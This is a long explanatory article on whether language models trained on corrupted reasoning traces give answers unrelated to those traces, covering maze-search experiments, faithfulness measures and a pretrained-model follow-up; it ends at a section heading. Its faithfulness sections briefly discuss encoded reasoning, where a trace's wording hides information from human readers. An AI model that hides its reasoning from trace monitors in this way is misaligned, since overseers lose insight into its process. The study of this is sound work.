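# Whether models trained on corrupted reasoning traces give answers decoupled from their own traces

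## Reasoning traces, corrupted training data and what "decoupled" can mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and starts again. Many current models write intermediate text before their final answer, such as a sum set out line by line, a list of relevant facts, or an approach tried and dropped. This text is the reasoning trace, or trace for short. Researchers often call it a chain of thought.

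Models often answer hard questions better when they write a reasoning trace first. The trace reads like a person working through the problem, so it is natural to take it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Engineers use traces for debugging, and safety researchers search them for signs of misbehaviour. Several groups have recently tested this assumption by training models on examples whose final answers are right but whose intermediate steps are wrong, scrambled or taken from another problem. Does such a model write wrong steps and still answer correctly? If so, does that show that it doesn't reach the answer by the reasoning it states?

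A trace here means the full raw text, which Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish from the tidied summaries that some products display. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, hid its trace and sometimes offered a summary, while DeepSeek's R1 printed its full trace, often pages long for a simple problem. Kambhampati and colleagues also object to the term "reasoning trace" because it suggests the steps a human might take, and they use "derivational trace" as a neutral substitute. The objection has some force, but the usual term does little harm as long as nobody treats it as evidence that the model reasons like a human. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the "reasoning tokens", which are the symbols the model computes with, from the "reasoning text", which is those same symbols as an English reader understands them. The tokens could help the computation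 even if the sentence they spell out is false.

### Training on question, trace and answer

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on worked examples. In the simplest version, each example is a question and its answer. The experiments on traces add a reasoning trace between the two. An answer-only model (called "solution-only", "vanilla" or "no trace" in the papers) is trained without traces and serves as a baseline. A correct-trace model is trained on examples in which every trace is sound. Some researchers start from random weights instead of a pretrained model, but the procedure is otherwise much the same.

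The mathematics is short. Write x for the question, s for the trace and y for the answer. The model produces s and y as one sequence, and the probability of each token depends on the question and on all the earlier tokens, as *CausalFlip* (2026) sets out. So the probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

p(s, y | x) = p(s | x) × p(y | x, s)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the example outputs more probable, which comes to the same thing as lowering the loss

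L = −log p(s | x) − log p(y | x, s)

The second term, for the answer given the question and the steps, is the standard training objective that Paul, West and colleagues (2024) give in *Making Reasoning Matter* for a model that answers from a trace. During training, the model predicts each token given the example's earlier tokens, a procedure known as teacher forcing. At test time, the model writes its own steps s, and then the answer y after them.

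The first term of the loss falls whenever the model gets better at predicting the text of the training traces, whatever that text says. The loss does not compare a step with the problem or check that 4 × 6 is 24. A model trained on traces in a certain format therefore learns to write traces in that format. In the question-answering data from *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), for instance, a typical trace begins with the type of question, followed by quotes of the facts to use. The sample outputs in the paper follow the same template, whether or not their contents are sound.

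Wrong steps also get into training data outside corruption experiments. Kambhampati and colleagues list human annotators, search algorithms that log their own operations, and other language models as sources of training traces. Developers who use model-written traces often keep the ones that end in a correct answer and ignore the steps before it. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) notes that the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero treated a wrong trace exactly like a correct one if it ended in the right answer. Filtering by final answer lets wrong steps through by accident, whereas the corruption experiments add them deliberately and usually on a large scale.

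### Three ways to spoil a trace

A corrupted trace is a training trace that researchers have made wrong, irrelevant or unreadable while leaving the final answer correct. In an invented example problem, a shop has 4 boxes of 6 pencils, sells 5 pencils and then receives 8 more. How many pencils does it have now?

| Kind of training trace | Text of the trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. 19 + 8 = 27. | 27 |
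| Wrong steps | 4 × 6 = 22. 22 − 5 = 17. 17 + 8 = 25. | 27 |
| Swapped | 3 × 7 = 21. 21 + 2 = 23. 23 − 9 = 14. | 27 |
| Shuffled | 24 × = 4 . 6 24 − 5 = 19. 19 + 8 = 27. | 27 |

The trace with wrong steps makes an error in the multiplication and reaches 25, but the answer given after it is still 27. Bhambri and colleagues build this kind of trace by choosing a wrong question type and wrong facts for each problem and keeping the right answer. The swapped trace contains correct arithmetic for a different problem (three crates of seven apples, two more apples, nine eaten). Valmeekam and colleagues make swapped traces by randomly permuting traces among the problems, so that each keeps the right form but has no connection to the problem it is paired with. To make shuffled traces, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, replace the opening sentences with a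 single block of the same tokens in random order and leave the remaining sentences intact.

These corruptions differ in how much information about the right answer they leave in the trace. A randomly swapped trace carries none. Knowing that some other sum came to 14 makes 27 neither more nor less likely. The second term of the loss is therefore lowest when the model answers from the question alone, so that p(y | x, s) = p(y | x). The first term is lowest when the model learns what traces look like in general, since nothing in the question predicts which one will appear.

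The shuffled trace, by contrast, still contains all its numbers, and its last line still ends in 27, so a model that can write such a last line at test time could copy the answer from it. Traces with wrong steps are an intermediate case because they still give some information about the answer. The 25 is at least close to 27, and a trace that reliably quotes a wrong fact from a passage rules that fact out.

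In the swapped case, even a trace with no information in it lets the network do more computation, because the network runs again for every token it writes, and later runs can use the intermediate results of earlier ones. The equation above only describes which facts an ideal answer would depend on, so experiments are needed to determine whether writing the trace helps an actual, limited network.

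### Validity, usefulness and dependence

Three questions about a model trained on corrupted reasoning traces are easy to confuse: whether the trace it writes is valid, whether writing a trace raises its accuracy, and whether its answer changes when the trace changes.

A trace is valid if it passes a step-by-step check against its problem. For synthetic grade-school math, Puduppully and colleagues use a checker that first parses the trace, then verifies that every name in a step was defined earlier, that every step uses exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity the question asks for. The pencil traces would fail a similar check at different points. The wrong-steps trace would fail on arithmetic, the swapped trace would pass on arithmetic but not match the problem, and the shuffled trace would fail to parse.

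A single bad step makes the whole trace invalid. The check is stricter than comparing numbers, because a step that reads the wrong quantity fails even if that quantity happens to have the right value. But it doesn't cover which operation combines two quantities, so a trace can pass with an addition where a multiplication belongs. Whether a trace is valid always depends on the checker. Valmeekam and colleagues replay a search algorithm's moves through a maze, while Bhambri and colleagues check the question type and the quoted facts.

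Researchers measure whether traces are useful by comparing two models. They train one on triples and the other on the same questions with only the answers, then test both on the same new problems. If the model that writes traces is more accurate on average, traces of that kind are useful. The comparison doesn't show how either model arrived at any particular answer. A shuffled trace would be invalid but still useful if it raised accuracy, while a valid trace isn't useful on a sum so easy that the answer-only model gets it right anyway.

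Both validity and usefulness can vary with the test problems. Suppose a model trains on sums of up to three steps. New three-step sums are in distribution because they differ from the training problems only in their details. Eight-step sums are out of distribution because they are harder, and sums of an unfamiliar kind are also out of distribution. Puduppully and colleagues train on problems of up to 15 operations and test on problems of 20 to 23. Valmeekam and colleagues vary the kind of problem instead, training on mazes from one generating algorithm and testing on mazes from others. A model that has only become good at familiar problems may do poorly on unfamiliar ones, so nearly every experiment in this area reports results for the two separately.

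Dependence on the trace is how much the final answer changes when someone edits the trace and keeps the question the same. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the answer doesn't necessarily depend on the trace just because the trace comes first. For example, a student who has seen the answer key can write out the working before the answer without using it to reach the answer.

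An answer can be decoupled from its trace in validity (the answer is right but the trace is invalid), in usefulness (the trace doesn't improve accuracy) or in dependence (changing the trace doesn't change the answer). None of these implies either of the others. For example, a model could write only invalid traces, yet be much more accurate with them and change its answer whenever someone altered them.

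Most readers of traces care about faithfulness, meaning whether a trace reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, take this definition from earlier work and distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and strict faithfulness is probably unattainable. They also warn against judging it by human-provided correct labels, because a wrong prediction needs explaining just as much as a right one.

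That warning applies to validity. If a model computes 4 × 6 = 22, continues from there and answers 25, its trace is invalid but may be faithful. A model that has memorized the answer 27 and then writes out the textbook derivation produces a valid but unfaithful trace. A validity check therefore cannot show whether a trace is faithful, and Puduppully and colleagues state explicitly that their experiments do not measure faithfulness.

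Dependence is closer to faithfulness, and some authors more or less equate the two. Paul and colleagues, for example, use "faithfulness" for how reliably a model uses its steps to arrive at a correct answer. But the two are different. Lanham and colleagues raise the possibility of encoded reasoning, in which the model's choice of words or punctuation carries information that no human reader would notice. The answer would then depend on the trace, but the trace, read as ordinary English, would misdescribe how the model reached that answer.

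### Counting right answers and valid traces

Experiments on validity come down to sorting test problems into four cells. The counts here are invented, for 100 problems.

| | Valid trace | Invalid trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80 out of 100. Of the 80 correct answers (top row), 60 have a valid trace (left column), so trace validity among correct answers is 60 / 80, or 75%. This conditional share differs from the joint share of problems with both a correct answer and a valid trace, which is 60 / 100.

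The distinction matters when problems get harder. Suppose accuracy drops so that only 40 of 100 answers are correct, 30 with valid traces and 10 with invalid ones. The joint share has halved, from 60% to 30%, but the conditional share is still 75%, so a correct answer is as good a sign of a valid trace as before.

The table can also be read by columns. Of the 65 valid traces, 60 (about 92%) precede a right answer, compared with 20 of the 35 invalid ones (about 57%). In this made-up model, a valid trace is a fair predictor of a right answer.

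Suppose a model never writes a valid trace, which is roughly what training only on swapped traces teaches. The left column of the table then holds two zeros. Trace validity among correct answers is 0 / 80 = 0%, and it would still be 0% if the model had 30 correct answers or 3. The accuracy of valid traces is 0 / 0, which is undefined, so we can't test whether this model does better when its trace is valid. We can only compare it with other models. If instead the top row is empty because the model gets nothing right, trace validity among correct answers is also undefined, and Valmeekam and colleagues mark one such case with a dash.

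### Two routes to an answer

A diagram of the ways a question can influence an answer helps explain how a model might give a correct answer after an invalid trace.

```
question ------------------------> answer     direct route
    |                                ^
    |                                |
    +----------> trace --------------+        route through the trace
```

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use diagrams of this sort that start from the instruction, which includes the task description and any examples as well as the question. If only the lower route operates, they call the structure a causal chain and describe the model as reasoning. If only the upper route operates, the trace and answer have a common cause and no other link, and the model is explaining an answer it has in effect already chosen. If both operate, they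 call the structure a full connection. In a fourth case, isolation, neither the instruction nor the trace affects the answer.

The design of language models allows both routes, because each token can depend on every token before it. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) extend the diagrams to reasoning models by adding a separate place for the long thinking stage that precedes the visible steps. They infer from the same design that models most likely mix reasoning and explaining.

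Paul and colleagues measure the effect of each route. If the pencil problem has 5 boxes instead of 4, the valid trace becomes 5 × 6 = 30, 30 − 5 = 25, 25 + 8 = 33. When that trace follows the original question about 4 boxes, a model that relies on the trace answers 33, and a model that relies on the question answers 27. The indirect effect is the average fall in accuracy when the trace changes in this way and the question stays the same. The direct effect is the average fall when the question changes and the trace stays the same, and a model can show both effects.

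Suppose a model writes "4 × 6 = 22. 24 − 5 = 19. 19 + 8 = 27." and answers 27. The trace is invalid, but the answer is correct. The model may have worked out the answer from the question alone, without using the trace. It may instead have copied 27 from the last step, in which case the error in the first step did not affect the answer because the second step used the correct value, 24. Or both routes may have led to 27, and either would have been enough.

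A swapped trace doesn't contain the 27 for the model to copy, so the direct route is much more plausible. The model may still have used the trace's tokens as working space. In that case, deleting the trace would make the answer worse, but rewording it would not. All of these explanations put the problem in the same cell of the table. A valid trace with a right answer doesn't settle the question either, since the direct route could also produce that pair. Telling the explanations apart requires intervening on the trace itself, and researchers still disagree about how much a right answer after a wrong trace proves about faithfulness.

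## Maze solvers trained on search traces from other mazes

Mazes suit this question because a standard algorithm can generate the training traces and a short program can check every step of the traces a model produces. Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models to solve mazes, pairing each maze with its own search trace for some models and with a trace from a different maze for others. They released a preprint in May 2025, using 50,000 training mazes, and published a fuller version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, using 500,000. Figures here come from the fuller version unless attributed to the preprint.

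### A* search and its log

Each maze is a 30-by-30 grid of free cells and walls. The model reads the start cell, the goal cell and the walls, and its final answer is a plan for getting from start to goal by single steps up, down, left or right. A plan is correct if it never enters a wall and ends at the goal, even if a shorter plan exists.

The training traces come from A* (pronounced "A star"), a textbook algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. Every cell n on these lists has two costs. One is g(n), the number of steps from the start to n. The other is h(n), an estimate of the steps left, which in these mazes is the Manhattan distance:

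h(n) = |x_n − x_goal| + |y_n − y_goal|

The Manhattan distance h(n) is the number of steps the rest of the route would take if there were no walls. A* repeatedly moves the cell with the lowest total f(n) = g(n) + h(n) from the open list to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. Once the goal is on the closed list, A* follows the links back to the start to get the route. Because the Manhattan distance never overestimates the steps left, no other route is shorter.

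The idea of turning these searches into training text comes from Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, who used it to train a model called Searchformer. Their program prints a "create" line whenever A* adds a cell to the open list and a "close" line whenever it moves one to the closed list. Each line gives the cell's coordinates and then its two costs, g and h, with the letter c in front to tell costs from coordinates. Here is an invented 3 by 3 maze, with S for the start, G for the goal and # for a wall:

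```
y=2    .    #    #
y=1    .    .    .
y=0    S    #    G
      x=0  x=1  x=2
```

The log of the search would be:

```
create 0 0 c0 c2
close  0 0 c0 c2
create 0 1 c1 c3
close  0 1 c1 c3
create 0 2 c2 c4
create 1 1 c2 c2
close  1 1 c2 c2
create 2 1 c3 c1
close  2 1 c3 c1
create 2 0 c4 c0
close  2 0 c4 c0
```

After closing cell (0,1), the search has two cells to choose from. Cell (0,2) has f = 2 + 4 = 6 and cell (1,1) has f = 2 + 2 = 4, so A* closes (1,1) and never returns to the dead end at (0,2). The plan after the trace lists the route as (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1), (2,0). In a 30 by 30 maze, a trace like this is often more than a thousand tokens long.

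### Replaying the log

Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a validator that replays a model's trace from the top, carrying out each operation on its own open and closed lists. It marks the trace invalid as soon as an operation breaks a rule. In the small maze, a line creating (1,0) would fail because that cell is a wall, and a line closing (2,1) at the start would fail because the search has not opened that cell. A trace also fails if it closes a cell twice, opens a cell that doesn't border the one it has just closed, or stops before closing the goal. The preprint also lists a rule that the search must always close a cell with the lowest f, so closing (0,2) while (1,1) is waiting would be an error too.

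The validator first parses the whole trace and reports a parsing error if any line is malformed. It also compares the trace with the plan, and flags a mismatch when the search is legal but the plan doesn't follow from it. It records only the first error in each response, since one illegal step tends to make later ones illegal as well.

### The model trained on correct traces

All the models use the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, with the vocabulary cut to the 944 tokens that mazes require. This reduces the parameter count from about 500 million to about 380 million. Training starts from random weights, so everything the models can do with a maze comes from these examples. Training on 500,000 mazes takes 250,000 steps.

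The main training mazes come from Wilson's algorithm, which joins random walks and erases their loops, leaving exactly one route between any two free cells. The test sets contain 1,000 mazes of each of five kinds. Three kinds have no loops: new Wilson mazes, Kruskal mazes, which have many short dead ends, and depth-first-search (DFS) mazes, which have long corridors. The other two kinds contain loops. "Drunkard's Walk" mazes are caves dug out of solid wall by a random walk, and Searchformer-style mazes have walls scattered over 30% to 50% of the grid. A second group of models trains on Searchformer-style mazes instead of Wilson mazes.

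On new Wilson mazes, the correct-trace model gave a correct plan 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those plans had a valid trace. On familiar problems like these, a correct plan from this model is therefore a very good sign that its trace is valid.

The link between valid traces and correct plans weakens on problems unlike the training data. In a test of length generalization, the share of correct plans with valid traces fell from 87.9% to 51.8% on longer problems. Nearly half of the correct plans for the longer problems therefore followed invalid traces, although the model had trained only on valid ones. The 87.9% starting figure is already lower than 97.7%, so the two tests are best treated separately. The correct-trace model trained on Searchformer-style mazes was less consistent from the start, with valid traces for 81.1% to 93.0% of its correct plans, depending on the test set. When Valmeekam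 and colleagues ran the validator on models that Lehnert and colleagues had trained earlier, they also found a fair number of correct plans after invalid traces, at every size from 15 million to 175 million parameters.

Such a model also learns something narrower than A*. In a companion experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues gave the Wilson-trained model 100 trivial problems with the start and goal in open space, which are easier for A* than any maze. The model solved five, and in many cases it kept writing until it exceeded its limit of 32,000 tokens. On Searchformer-style mazes, the length of its traces had almost no correlation with difficulty (0.02), so a long trace there is not evidence of a hard search.

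### Swapping the traces

The swapped model differs from the correct-trace model only in its training traces, each of which is the A* log of some other maze. It solved 83.3% of Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for the correct-trace model and 10.0% for the answer-only model. None of its traces was valid on this or any other test set.

The 3.4-point gap between the first two models is weak evidence that either is better. With 1,000 test mazes, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.7 points from chance alone, and retraining can shift a score by a few points more. It is safer to treat the result as a tie, and Valmeekam and colleagues call the performance "largely comparable". Even a tie is surprising, because one of the two models was trained only on traces unrelated to their mazes. The preprint found a similar result with a tenth of the data: 51.6% for swapped traces, 50.1% for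 correct ones and 4.0% for none.

Among the models trained on Searchformer-style mazes, the swapped model clearly has the highest percentage of correct plans. The table shows this percentage for each model, including repeat runs. "New seed" means training again from different random starting weights, and "new shuffle" means pairing the mazes and traces differently.

| Test mazes | Correct traces | Correct traces, new seed | Swapped | Swapped, new seed | Swapped, new shuffle |
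|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8 | 43.3 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 42.8 |
| Kruskal | 44.6 | 44.3 | 51.0 | 54.9 | 49.6 |
| DFS | 19.9 | 20.6 | 29.0 | 30.7 | 28.8 |
| Drunkard | 62.1 | 66.3 | 95.4 | 87.8 | 92.5 |
| Searchformer-style | 56.2 | 64.9 | 89.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 |

On Drunkard mazes, the swapped model solved 95.4% and the correct-trace model 62.1%. Scores varied by up to nine points between repeat runs, but even the worst swapped run beat the best correct-trace run by more than 20 points on both kinds of maze with loops. On Wilson mazes, the runs overlap, and the reshuffled model (42.8%) did slightly worse than the second correct-trace model (43.3%). Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results as "statistically robust" to different starting weights. Two runs per condition are too few to establish this for the small gaps, though the large gaps are clear.

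The repeat runs also include trace-validity figures, but those for the second correct-trace run appear to be mislabeled. The heading describes them as trace validity among correct plans, which was 89.0% in the first run. On every test set, though, the new figure is slightly below the model's accuracy (42.6% against 43.3% on Wilson mazes), so the figures look like the share of all mazes with both a correct plan and a valid trace. They therefore don't show that validity fell sharply when the seed changed.

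The swapped model leads by 33 points on Searchformer-style mazes, the kind these models trained on, so generalizing to unfamiliar mazes can't fully explain the large gaps. The two kinds of maze where it is far ahead have loops and open spaces, with many correct plans, while the other three have a single route that the model must find exactly. Moving roughly toward the goal and stepping around walls will solve many open caves, but will rarely solve a tree of corridors. This pattern would fit a model that works out its plan directly from the maze, although the accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

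### What the swapped model writes

The validator's record of first errors shows that most responses behind the 0% trace validity are neither gibberish nor flawed searches of the right maze. The percentages below appear to pool all 5,000 test mazes for each model.

| First error in the response | Correct traces, Wilson | Swapped, Wilson | Correct traces, Searchformer-style | Swapped, Searchformer-style |
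|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed line | 35.8 | 10.1 | 31.1 | 4.5 |
| Closes a cell that isn't on the open list | 10.2 | 59.4 | 18.0 | 61.4 |
| Explores a wall | 3.0 | 30.5 | 3.3 | 34.1 |
| Legal search, but the plan doesn't match | 8.2 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| No error | 42.6 | 0 | 39.7 | 0 |

About 90% of the Wilson-trained swapped model's traces parse fully as A* logs, against 64% of the correct-trace model's. The swapped model's traces fail validation because they generally start from a cell that isn't the start of the given maze. The validator records a wall error if that cell is a wall, and otherwise records that the trace closed a cell that was never on the open list. About a third of the traces that parse have wall errors, which is roughly what we'd expect if the starting cell were unrelated to the maze's layout.

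Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model writes the search of a different maze, which is also what the training objective favours. The validator stops at the first error, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the log is a legal search of a single imaginary maze or a series of plausible lines that fit no maze, but in either case the log has no bearing on the problem.

Among the correct-trace models, the one trained on Searchformer-style mazes gives a correct plan much more often when its trace follows the rules of the search. Combining this table with the accuracy and validity figures for the five test sets shows that about 46% of its traces follow the rules (39.7% with no error and 6.7% with a mismatched plan), and roughly 83% of those come with a correct plan. Only about 11% of the traces that break a rule do. This is a strong association by most standards, though trace validity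 is an imperfect predictor of a correct solution. Valmeekam and colleagues write that it is not a reliable one.

Part of that association must come from difficulty, since a hard maze can spoil both the trace and the plan. Another part may arise because the correct-trace model takes its plan from its trace and fails when a long log contains an error. The swapped model learned to give the right plan after a log unrelated to the maze, so an error in the log has little effect on its plan. If the correct-trace model does depend on its trace in this way, the swapped model leads partly because it lacks that weakness, which would not show that traces don't matter.

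In 8.2% of the Wilson-trained correct-trace model's responses, the search is legal but the plan departs from it. Valmeekam and colleagues interpret this as a lack of faithfulness between trace and answer. In loop-free mazes, these plans are nearly always wrong, because a legal search that reaches the goal has found the only route. The mismatches show that the plan can differ from the trace, but they aren't examples of a model reaching the right answer by a hidden, better method.

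### Swapping only part of the data

Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of swapped traces among 50,000 Wilson training mazes and found that accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when none or all of the traces were swapped. If irrelevant traces did no harm, a mix of correct and swapped traces should have worked about as well as either kind alone. The mixed models scored as follows, with accuracy first and trace validity among correct plans second.

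| Share of traces swapped | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 64.7% / 84.9% | 67.9% / 88.2% | 44.5% / 73.5% |
| One half | 61.8% / 81.2% | 56.7% / 77.0% | 42.0% / 71.7% |
| Three quarters | 60.0% / 30.3% | 58.0% / 31.2% | 41.6% / 28.4% |

The preprint's scores of about 50% also came from 50,000 mazes, but with shorter training runs, so they don't belong on this curve. All three mixed models solved at most 0.3% of Searchformer-style mazes. Models trained on Wilson mazes generalize poorly to other kinds, whatever traces they were trained on.

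Valmeekam and colleagues take the curve to mean that a consistent format matters more than a meaningful one. "Format" here has to include whether a trace relates to its maze, because that is what varies within a mixed training set. Correct and swapped traces use exactly the same create and close lines.

This variation should hurt performance because it gives the model more to learn. A model trained only on correct traces can learn to search and then copy the route, while one trained only on swapped traces can learn to ignore the trace and plan from the maze. A mixed model has to learn both methods, with fewer examples of each, and to tell which one a given trace calls for. The three-quarters model seems to do this. Out of 100 Wilson mazes, it solves about 18 after a valid trace and 42 after an invalid one, so it reaches right answers both ways. If this explanation is right, meaning does matter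 to a model trained on meaningful traces, and the curve doesn't show that the correct-trace model ignores the content of its trace.

### What the irrelevant tokens contribute

The experiment shows that a model can benefit greatly from training on traces whose content is irrelevant to the maze. The model trained on swapped traces solves 83.3% of Wilson mazes, while the model trained without traces solves 10.0%. The swapped model's answers are still completely decoupled from trace validity, in the sense defined earlier. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that intermediate tokens may act as a "prompt augmentation", extra text that makes a right answer more likely without having to mean anything to a reader.

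How much the 73-point gap shows depends on whether the answer-only model's 10.0% is a fair baseline. That model had the same architecture and the same mazes, and the published settings give one learning rate and one number of steps for all runs on a training set of that size, so in that sense its training was comparable. But the same settings may not suit short plans and long logs equally well. Each example with a trace also contains far more text to learn from, since Lehnert and colleagues found that adding the search log made sequences 10 to 100 times longer. The model trained on traces therefore used much more computation over the same number of steps.

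Other work on mazes suggests that 10.0% is low because of how the model learned. A model trained to predict the next token of a plan always sees the correct route so far, so it can guess most moves by continuing down the corridor and gets little practice at looking ahead. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) instead hid random parts of the text and trained the model to fill them in from the rest. On 30 by 30 Searchformer-style mazes, an 8-million-parameter model trained this way without traces found the exact shortest path 85.5% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the best published next-token model also trained without traces. Longer training doesn't seem to close that gap, because their own next-token models made up to 3,000 passes over 100,000 DFS mazes and still solved only 18.8% at the largest size.

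So a network can solve these mazes without traces, and a larger pretrained model fine-tuned on plans alone solves nearly all the Wilson mazes, as the next section describes. The traces are useful here for a small model trained from scratch with next-token prediction. Within those limits the comparison still holds. The swapped model was also trained with next-token prediction, on the same plans and with the same incentive to follow corridors, and something about the irrelevant traces helped it overcome that difficulty.

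The correct-trace baseline may also be weak. Nolte and colleagues cite a next-token model of 175 million parameters, trained with A* traces on Searchformer-style mazes, that matched the shortest path exactly 70.2% of the time. The larger correct-trace model of Valmeekam and colleagues scored 56.2% and 64.9% in its two runs on such mazes, under a more lenient rule. The architectures and training differ, so this is only a hint, but the swapped model may lead partly because the correct-trace model hadn't learned as well as it could have.

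The Searchformer-style results also lack an answer-only baseline, which Valmeekam and colleagues report only for Wilson training. The swapped-trace model's 95.4% on Drunkard mazes therefore shows that swapped traces beat correct ones there, but not how much either improves on training without traces. The nearest substitute is the answer-only model in *Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), which found a correct plan for 54.1% of Searchformer-style mazes when it had 64 attempts at each. The swapped-trace model scored well above that, at 89.1%, but it is far larger and was trained on five times as many mazes.

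Su and colleagues also give the best reason to be cautious about what the trace tokens do. They trained a model on A* logs with parts randomly removed, and in one of every twenty examples they removed the whole log and left only the plan. The model can answer with or without a trace on request. Without a trace, it found a shortest path within 64 attempts for 80.0% of 30 by 30 mazes, compared with 30.0% for an answer-only model of the same size. Writing the trace first raised its score to 97.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on traces rather than from writing them at test time.

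Valmeekam and colleagues cite this model as further evidence that traces needn't be correct, since a log with missing steps is no longer a faithful record of an A* run. But a shortened log still describes the right maze, so removing steps corrupts the trace much less than swapping in a log from another maze.

The same split could apply to swapped traces. A log from another maze still teaches a network which cells border each other and how coordinates relate to distances, and this might be what the answer-only model never learns from plans alone. Or the long irrelevant log might give the network room to compute before it commits to a first move. In the first case the tokens a swapped model writes at test time could be idle after all, and in the second they do real work that no reader could see in them. (The maze result is not a general rule: in the grade-school math of Puduppully and colleagues,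 swapped traces worked only on shorter problems.)

Training a model on swapped traces, with an occasional example that has no trace, would help distinguish these two accounts. Su and colleagues trained a model this way with real traces. The difference between the model's scores with and without a trace would measure what writing the irrelevant trace contributes. Comparing separately trained models can't distinguish the accounts. Removing the trace from the output of a model trained only on swapped traces wouldn't quite do so either, because that model has never answered without a trace and might fail from unfamiliarity alone.

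## The maze experiment repeated on a pretrained model and after reinforcement learning

The earlier maze models started from random weights and learned only by imitating examples. Commercial reasoning models usually start from a large pretrained network, which developers then train further with reinforcement learning. Valmeekam and colleagues tested each difference separately. In the pretrained model, irrelevant traces no longer improved accuracy. Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate on familiar mazes, but trace validity rose in some models, fell in others and stayed at zero in those trained on fully swapped traces.

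### Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-base, an open pretrained language model with about 20 times as many parameters as the small maze models. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each version trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes, going through the set about four times. The A* traces were in structured English, with one fixed sentence for adding a cell to the open list and another for closing it, so a program can still check every step.

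The table gives each model's percentage of correct plans. The last column gives the percentage of the correct-trace model's correct plans that had valid traces. For the swapped model, that figure is 0% on every kind of maze.

| Test mazes | Base, no fine-tuning | Answer-only | Swapped traces | Correct traces | Trace validity, correct-trace model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 1.3 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
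| Kruskal | 1.5 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| DFS | 1.3 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Drunkard | 14.5 | 61.5 | 38.1 | 53.4 | 33.7 |
| Searchformer-style | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

The swapped model solves 98.0% of Wilson mazes without producing a valid trace, and Valmeekam and colleagues emphasize the gain over the base model, which solves 1.3%. The answer-only model solves 99.7% and also beats the swapped model on Kruskal, DFS and Drunkard mazes. The swapped model does better only on Searchformer-style mazes, where both models score below 1%. Training on mazes and their plans is therefore enough to explain the gain over the base model, and the irrelevant traces add nothing to it.

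This is clearer evidence than anything from the small models that the trace does not help produce the answer. Among the small models, the swapped model beat the answer-only model by 73 points, and that lead had to come from the traces somehow. Here the swapped model has no such lead. The answer-only model shows that this network can get from maze to plan without writing anything in between, and the simplest explanation is that the swapped model does the same after printing a trace for a different maze. Its answers are decoupled from its traces in both validity and usefulness. Whether its answers depend on its traces is still untested, because Valmeekam and colleagues report no run in which they edited or removed this model's traces.

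The scores on Wilson mazes alone are weak evidence about usefulness, since a model at 99.7% has almost no room to improve, so the DFS mazes are more informative. The answer-only model fails on about a fifth of them, and the swapped model does no better. The correct-trace model solves 99.3%, with a valid trace before every correct plan. Writing out a search therefore helps a great deal on these long corridors if the model searches the right maze.

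The small models trained on Wilson mazes showed no such advantage. On DFS mazes, they scored 54.0% with correct traces and 52.6% with swapped ones. One likely reason is that a search log is only useful to a model that can write it accurately. The small correct-trace model often made errors in its logs, whereas the fine-tuned Qwen model almost never did on mazes without loops. The two experiments also differ in trace format and amount of data, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

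On mazes with loops, correct traces help much less. The correct-trace model solves 53.4% of Drunkard mazes, fewer than the answer-only model, and about two thirds of its correct plans follow an invalid trace. The swapped model does even worse, scoring 23 points below the answer-only model. An irrelevant trace seems to do little harm on familiar mazes but can substantially reduce accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

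Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models. Both sets of results show that correct answers can follow invalid traces. But they differ on how useful the traces are, and the new results don't support the claim that swapped traces generalize better, because the swapped model scores below the correct-trace model on all five kinds of maze.

They also call the results preliminary and caution that Qwen may already have trained on maze problems, in which case fine-tuning only had to teach it the answer format. The base model's 1.3% doesn't rule this out, since a model able to solve mazes could still fail to print the path in the required form. The answer-only model's 0.2% on Searchformer-style mazes is evidence against a general maze-solving ability, but not against familiarity with mazes like Wilson's. If Qwen had already trained on mazes,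 we can learn little from the run about how a network learns from irrelevant traces. The run would still show that a model able to solve a problem directly can learn to print an irrelevant log first with very little loss of accuracy.

### Rewarding only the final answer

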